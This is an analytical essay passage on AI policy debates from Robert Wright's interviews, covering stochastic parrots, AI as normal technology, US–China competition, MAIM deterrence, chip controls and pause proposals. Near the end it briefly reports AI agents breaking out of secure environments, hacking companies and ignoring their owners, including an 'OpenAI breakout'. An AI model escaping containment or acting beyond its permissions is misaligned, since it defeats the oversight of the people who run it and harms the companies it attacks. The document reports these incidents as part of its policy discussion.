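Bender and three colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021. The reference article *Stochastic parrot* defines it as a metaphor for systems that mimic text statistically without real understanding. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Such a system works out which words are likely to come next, picks one, and repeats the process.

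Bender starts from the idea that language pairs forms with meanings. Text contains only the forms, she argues, so a system that learns from text alone can learn only patterns of form. With Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, she had earlier imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts to impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other person meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

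This makes Bender's view testable, unlike Searle's. Searle's room answers every question perfectly, while the octopus should fail on problems its messages don't already cover. The mathematics of 2026 is a good test, since nobody can copy the solution to an open problem. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), discussed an AI-found counterexample to another old conjecture. The counterexample was quick to check, but Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find it by brute force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

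These results refute the stochastic parrot as an account of what AI can do, but they don't quite refute Bender's claim about text, because developers no longer train models on text alone. They also reward answers that turn out to be right, which is like letting the octopus test its weapons and find out which ones work. The hostile review *“The AI Con” Con* complains that the book ignores this stage of training. One of the listeners who sided with Marcus imagined a society in which every text says that 2 + 2 = 5, and argued that a model trained on those texts would say so too. It probably would if it had only the texts, but a model whose developers also reward proofs that pass a mechanical check has a way to correct the mistake.

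Bender's deeper objection, which no theorem can answer, is that Wright's definition of understanding assumes that brains process information. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) points out that people have usually described the mind in terms of the technology of their day. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, and Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano. The computer may be one more such metaphor. This is a good reason for caution, but a fashionable comparison can still be correct, and the computer comparison has led to far more detailed and testable models than the piano comparison did.

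The same article says that marketers group separate systems, each built for a task such as chess, translation or protein folding, under the name "AI". That was a fair description for most of the field's history, but it fits less well now that one general-purpose model can translate, write software and do research mathematics.

The debate got stuck on whether AIs are conscious. Wright asked how Bender and Hanna could know that they aren't, when nobody can be certain even about other people. According to *“The AI Con” Con*, Bender answered that she talks only to people who take her humanity for granted from the start. Her reply doesn't address Wright's question, which made a standard philosophical point about other minds and didn't challenge her humanity. It does show why the two sides had trouble arguing, since Wright considers the comparison between people and machines an open question, while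 Bender and Hanna think it devalues people.

### Boosters, doomers and present harms

Near the start of the interview, Wright asked about the spectrum from AI boosters to AI doomers, which Bender and Hanna reject entirely. They told KQED that they see the two camps as two sides of the same coin. Boosters say AI will save the world and doomers say AI will end it, so both advertise its power and draw attention away from the harm it does now. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), they discussed AI's effects on workers, the quality of information and the environment. Their book adds the examples of facial analysis that fails on darker skin and airport scanners that single out transgender travelers.

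Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Wright in June, recalled that Wright kept naming things AI could do and the guests kept answering that it was useless. Rozenshtein found the episode hard to listen to but thought it might be one of the best he had ever heard. Wright told him that most of the skepticism he encounters comes from the left, often from friends. Some of those friends think companies are trying to sell stock when they talk about AI taking over the world.

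Companies do have that motive, but it doesn't show that the danger isn't real, and it can't explain people like Holly Elmore, who has no AI to sell and wants the companies to stop. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes another of Bender's arguments, in which she suggests replacing "AI" with the mock acronym "SALAMI" and asking whether the SALAMI understands. That question sounds silly, but so does asking whether three pounds of fat and water understands, which is roughly what a human brain is.

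*“The AI Con” Con* accuses Bender and Hanna of inconsistency for saying both that AI is useless and that it will replace workers, but both claims can be true. An employer may replace a good illustrator with a worse program because it is cheaper, and the remaining staff may then spend their days correcting its mistakes. In the debate, Bender predicted that AI would make people's jobs worse rather than take them.

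By late 2026 the claim that AI is useless was plainly false, but the claim that it causes harm now never depended on that. A system that can settle an old conjecture can still misidentify a suspect or give a patient bad advice, and people will use it in more places as it becomes more useful. It is also unclear whether worrying about future dangers makes it harder to deal with present ones. Some remedies would help with both, such as making companies test their systems and holding them responsible for the damage.

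### Normal technology

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto and a frequent guest, has milder doubts. In February 2026 he and Wright discussed whether people were exaggerating reports that AI was speeding up. The chapter titles of *The AI Apocalypse Cometh?* (Wright, 2026) include two questions about the pace of social change, "What would a true AI revolution look like?" and "Has AI really made much of a difference?", but don't give Bloom's answers. Someone can be impressed by a chatbot and still notice that most people's lives have changed little.

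Kapoor offers a theory of why that might be so. Wright released their 90-minute conversation on November 24, 2026. It centered on Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), an essay in *AI as Normal Technology* that Kapoor wrote with his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool rather than something like a separate species, which is nearly the opposite of how Max Tegmark presented it in his interview. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

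The prediction rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users try these products, and eventually people reorganize what they do around them. Each stage has its own delays, and faster invention doesn't remove the later ones. Factories gained little from electricity at first, because owners just replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

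Narayanan also stresses the gap between models and products. A high test score doesn't show that a product is useful, partly because work usually has many steps. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't catch its own errors will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time. A hospital or a bank would want much better odds, and would want to know who is liable when something goes wrong.

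Wright asked Kapoor within the first six minutes what would make a technology "abnormal". In the spring he had opened an interview with Timothy B. Lee by asking whether AI is a normal technology, and his chapter list shows that they then discussed Mythos and the "METR curve", a graph of how long a task AI can complete on its own. The public chapter titles don't show how Kapoor answered. Wright's own answer would probably include competition, which he had stressed to Rozenshtein. Labs race to build the systems, and companies and countries race to adopt them. A firm that would prefer to take twenty years to reorganize may not be able to if a rival does it in three.

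The proofs of 2026 don't refute Kapoor's thesis, because mathematics has few of the obstacles he describes. A proof doesn't require a license, insurance or a patient's consent, and a computer can often check it. But the proofs show that invention can be very fast, so his prediction now depends almost entirely on the later stages staying slow. The evidence on those stages is mixed. *“The AI Con” Con* puts the share of the world's population that uses AI at about 15%, which is very fast adoption for such a new product. But a person can start using a chatbot in a minute, while reorganizing a court system or a hospital takes much longer.

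The thesis is weakest on deliberate harm. Slow adoption protects people from their own institutions' misuse of AI, but not from someone else using AI against them. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still lose its records to a criminal who uses one. Wright cited finding security flaws as an example of something AI now does far better than people. If he is right, slow institutions make this danger worse, because a hospital that is slow to adopt AI will also be slow to fix its software.

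## The US–China race and proposals to slow AI

The rivalry between the United States and China worries Wright more than any other. In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, Wright (2023) called a cold war between the two AI superpowers "a recipe for apocalypse". Almost every proposal to slow AI meets the objection that China wouldn't slow down too.

### Deterrence by sabotage

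In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks published the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Wright released his interview with Hendrycks the same day. They mainly discussed *mutually assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, the paper's term for a situation in which fear of sabotage keeps any country from trying to dominate the others through AI.

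The reasoning starts from the belief that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. If so, its rivals can't safely wait. Once a country seems close, the others have a strong reason to sabotage its project by hacking its data centers or, if that fails, bombing them. Every government can foresee this, so none should make an obvious bid for dominance.

The name MAIM alludes to mutually assured destruction, or MAD, which has helped keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAD, each side knows that if it launches its missiles, enough of the enemy's will survive to destroy it in return. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, and the retaliation comes afterwards. Under MAIM, a country has to punish its rival while the rival is still doing research, and the rival may well see this as an unprovoked attack.

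Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than nuclear war, so it deters only if it is much more certain. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 if saboteurs wrecked its project. Racing is worthwhile on average unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 100/120, or about 83%. If the punishment is instead a nuclear war, with a loss of 10,000, a 1% chance is enough to deter. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large with any plausible ones.

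Wright objected that the rules are fuzzier under MAIM than under MAD and that each side's actions are easier to misread. MAIM can keep the peace only if governments are good at telling when a rival feels threatened, which takes cognitive empathy. Wright thinks the US has historically been very bad at this. His example was the American chip limits, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang all support.

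A dispute in autumn 2025 gives his objection some support. The US extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, which American officials presented as closing a loophole. China responded with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, and President Trump threatened a 100% tariff. Wright (2025) discussed the dispute with Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at Albright Stonebridge Group, in *The US-China Microchip-Minerals Showdown*, where the American rule appears in the chapter list as "the real escalation". The two governments reached a truce within weeks, so a misreading doesn't have to end in disaster, though a cyberattack would be harder to withdraw than a tariff threat.

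As remedies, Hendrycks and his co-authors had proposed that governments say in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and use AI to help inspect each other's projects without exposing secrets. Wright didn't think such measures would be enough. The best reply is probably that MAIM describes the position countries are already in. Data centers are fairly easy to sabotage, and a nuclear power is unlikely to do nothing while a rival prepares to dominate it. Countries would then be choosing only whether to agree on some rules for sabotage. Wright could accept this and still be right that the situation is dangerous, because the threat of sabotage can be real without making anyone safer.

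### Chips and Taiwan

Wright also believes that the chip controls make a war over Taiwan likelier. He explained this at length to Nathan Labenz on November 26, 2024. Wright (2024), in *AI and the China Question*, put the last part of their conversation behind his paywall, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* has a public transcript. The argument goes like this:

1. A few years ago, both China and the West got their best AI chips from factories in Taiwan that belong to a company called TSMC.
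2. A war would probably put those factories out of action. Someone might bomb them, and if nobody did, the Dutch company that supplies their most advanced machines could stop supporting them.
3. Both sides therefore stood to lose their best chips, which gave both a reason to avoid war.
4. The controls cut China off from those chips, apart from what it can get on the black market.
5. China now has less to lose, so it is likelier to invade.

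The first three steps are sound. Labenz added that a speck of dust can ruin a chip, and that engineers from the Dutch company ASML work in the factories to keep the machines running. The fourth step is only partly true. Besides smuggling chips, Chinese companies could at the time rent computing power in foreign data centers, such as Amazon's in Singapore. Taiwan also makes huge numbers of ordinary chips for cars and many other products. Wright replied that many of these are low-performance chips, and Labenz agreed that there are other sources, but a war would still do China great harm.

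The last step is the weakest. Wright himself listed other strong reasons for China not to invade, including sanctions and an economy already in trouble. The controls may also give the US more reason to defend Taiwan, if American leaders think their lead in AI depends on it, and that would make an invasion riskier for China. Wright said nobody could argue with the game theory, but it shows only that one of many reasons against invading has weakened.

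He also has a more alarming version, which borrows from MAIM. If the US seemed close to AGI and China didn't, China might want to destroy the factories as a goal in itself. Labenz had discussed this with the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who asked why TSMC was still there if China's leaders believed what American AI leaders believe. Mowshowitz answered that they didn't believe it in their gut. Wright suspected they were only starting to take it seriously. Two years later, AI is far more capable and China still hasn't attacked, which counts somewhat against this version but not against the milder one.

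Defenders of the controls worry more about China getting ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the US had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the policy came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. A slightly higher risk of war might be worth accepting if that belief is true, but the controls look much worse if it isn't, because they also push China to build a chip industry that the US can't cut off.

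Labenz disliked anything that separated the two economies, because that makes war easier, but he also didn't think the US should accept being unable to make advanced chips at home. He had just been to a conference in Berkeley where large majorities of both the AI safety and the national security people seemed to support the controls, and he couldn't see why their worries would lead them to that position. When he asked a former national security official there how China would respond to American plans, the official admitted to having no good answer. In a war game at the same event, set in 2027, the US and China ended up at war even though the AIs were fairly benign.

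Of Wright's guests, Triolo has agreed with him most clearly. Wright told Labenz that in Triolo he had finally found someone who had written about the Taiwan problem. Wright and Triolo's earlier conversation, *Is the Chip War against China Backfiring?* (Wright, 2024), published that October, has chapters on how Biden had boosted China's chip industry and on Triolo's view that the restrictions were unprecedented.

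The other analysts' positions are harder to determine because the public record lists the topics they discussed but not their answers. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed whether the chip war was smart, but Bloggingheads.tv (2026) doesn't give his verdict. In June 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute spent about twelve minutes with Wright comparing MAD with MAIM. *The US-China AI Race* (Wright, 2026) also lists a chapter called "The case against global AI governance", which was presumably Fedasiuk's case, since Wright favors such governance.

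The longest chapter of Wright's April 2026 interview with Lennart Heim was about whether "superhacker AIs" like Anthropic's Mythos could lead the two countries to cooperate. The idea has some merit, because hospitals and banks in both countries are vulnerable to criminals with such a model. But a model that is good at finding security flaws would also be good at sabotaging data centers. That would make the threat behind MAIM more believable, but also make it easier for a government to act on a false alarm.

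### The argument with Dario Amodei

Wright's main example of a China hawk in the AI industry is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. This surprised many people because the company is known for caution. Most of Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the good that AI could do, especially in medicine. A much shorter part proposes that democracies use their lead in AI and their control of chips to isolate their adversaries, who would eventually agree to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

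Wright asked what "competing" meant, since China would surely still be allowed to sell things. Labenz wondered whether the Chinese government was supposed to survive the deal. Wright also doubted that the US could spend years making China hate it and then convince China that Americans meant well, especially with a presidential election every four years.

Wright thinks fear of China often rests on an assumption that it wants to impose its form of government on other countries. He sees no good evidence of this. He thinks China will do business with anybody, and that Americans who believe otherwise are projecting their own foreign policy onto it. He may be right about China's aims so far, but a country can be dangerous without exporting its political system, as China is to Taiwan. An overwhelming advantage in AI might also give China new aims.

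In the March 2026 interview with Shapira, Wright called Amodei more of a militarist about China than the head of any other major AI company, leaving Elon Musk aside. Amodei had just fallen out with the Pentagon because he wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Wright thought Amodei's concern for civil liberties was genuine, but pointed out that Amodei objected to autonomous weapons only because the models weren't reliable enough yet. Still, "militarist" seems too strong for someone who lost government contracts over limits on military use, and "hawk" is fairer.

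Shapira's explanation was that Amodei has always believed people can control AI, so he cares most about the right people winning. Shapira thinks AI should instead unite humanity against a common danger. Wright agreed that Amodei has a lot of faith in alignment, and in himself as the person to achieve it.

Amodei has since moved some way toward his critics. In September he called on the leading labs to slow how fast they improve their models, as Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Sam Altman and Musk quickly signed on, and the White House pushed back. But Amodei still opposes a halt. On November 30, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built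 safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

The first reason assumes that a lead in AI would turn into power over other countries. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby points out that atomic bombs have been used in war only while the US alone had them. One war is weak evidence, but it suggests that it might be safer for China to be close behind in AI than far behind.

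### Ways to slow down

Holly Elmore wants a pause, which for her group mainly means halting large training runs. Wright says she doesn't mind whether people support a pause because they fear extinction, unemployment or something else. In February 2026 she argued on the show for naming and shaming people who fuel the race even though they understand its dangers. She returned on July 30, when she and Wright discussed whether a public letter about "pacing" AI had asked for too little.

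Wright largely shares her aim. He told Shapira that he was fed up with people who reject a rule just because it would slow AI down, since he considers slowing down "a feature, not a bug". Even if training stopped immediately, he said, people would go on finding new uses for existing models. However, chips would keep improving during a pause in training. When the pause ended, companies could make a sudden jump instead of a series of smaller steps, which are easier to learn from.

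An international pause would also need a way to catch cheating. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI discussed an inspections regime with Wright in March 2026, and they compared AI with nuclear weapons. The comparison fails partly because a data center looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing, as Labenz had complained. But training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could count chips and check how their owners use them. This would get harder if China built a separate supply chain, which gives Wright another argument against the export controls.

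In May 2023, Wright and Samuel Hammond discussed Hammond's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. The leading American companies would tell the government their plans in confidence, work together on safety, and test dangerous models in isolated government data centers. This might ease the race between American companies, but Beijing could easily mistake it for a project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned against that kind of project because rivals would notice it and have strong reason to sabotage it.

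Wright also discussed regulation with Connor Leahy in autumn 2026, and he spoke with David Krueger in August about the OpenAI breakout. Incidents like the breakout could strengthen the case for international rules, since neither the US nor the Chinese government wants an AI that ignores its owners.

### "But China!"

The usual objection to all these plans is that China would pull ahead. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) raised it even against Amodei's modest proposal. Anthropic itself had used a version of this objection when, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, it called a pause impossible for now because it might let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Kuo, in *But China!*, reports that Wright considers "But China!" the talking point most likely to lead people astray.

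Wright answers that the objection is a reason to work on relations with China. He told Shapira that the two countries should build transparency and trust, as the nuclear powers did to avoid destroying the world. In 2024 he had told Labenz how this might work. The US would stop lecturing China about human rights and drop the related sanctions, which Wright thinks mostly hurt the people they are supposed to help. China would promise not to invade Taiwan, or stage threatening military displays around it, for the rest of the president's term. In return the US would send Taiwan no more weapons, and the president would try to prevent provocative visits there by American politicians. Once they trusted each other more, the two countries could let inspectors into their data centers and regularly exchange data. Wright admitted that Beijing might refuse, but was confident that nobody had tried.

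This is more concrete than most calls for cooperation, but it is risky for Taiwan, which would stop getting American weapons in exchange for a promise that expires within a few years. If China broke the promise, Taiwan would not have those weapons. Wright's complaint about America's changing presidents also applies to his own plan, since Beijing would have to expect the next president to cancel it. He compares the plan to an agreement with Britain, which he thinks the US could easily reach, but this shows only that inspections are easy between countries that already trust each other. The Soviet Union is a better precedent because it accepted inspectors while it was still an adversary.

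By September 2026 there were signs of the kind of conversation he wanted. Hyams (2026) wrote in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that Trump and Xi Jinping would discuss AI policy at the White House that week, after a series of reports of AI agents breaking out of secure environments and hacking companies.

On November 20, not long after debating a pause and China with Jeremie Harris, Wright called for a national pause. This goes further than the plan he gave Labenz, in which trust came before restraint. A national pause begins with American restraint, so it has to allow for the possibility that China keeps going. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) had just attacked the idea of stopping unilaterally with no plan for what to do if the race continues. He would rather have the most careful companies keep their lead and, if a global pause fails, use it for alignment research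 at the last possible moment.

Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a pause can be conditional. A company could stop training, invite others to do the same, and resume if they don't. Lifland recommends something similar for the US as a whole. It would pause as soon as possible to show Beijing that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

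A conditional pause limits what the US can lose. If the US has a six-month lead and pauses for three months while China continues at the same speed, it will still be three months ahead. But someone has to judge whether China is slowing down, and the evidence is likely to be ambiguous. Three months might be enough to find out whether Beijing is willing to talk, but probably not to build the trust that Wright told Labenz would have to come first.
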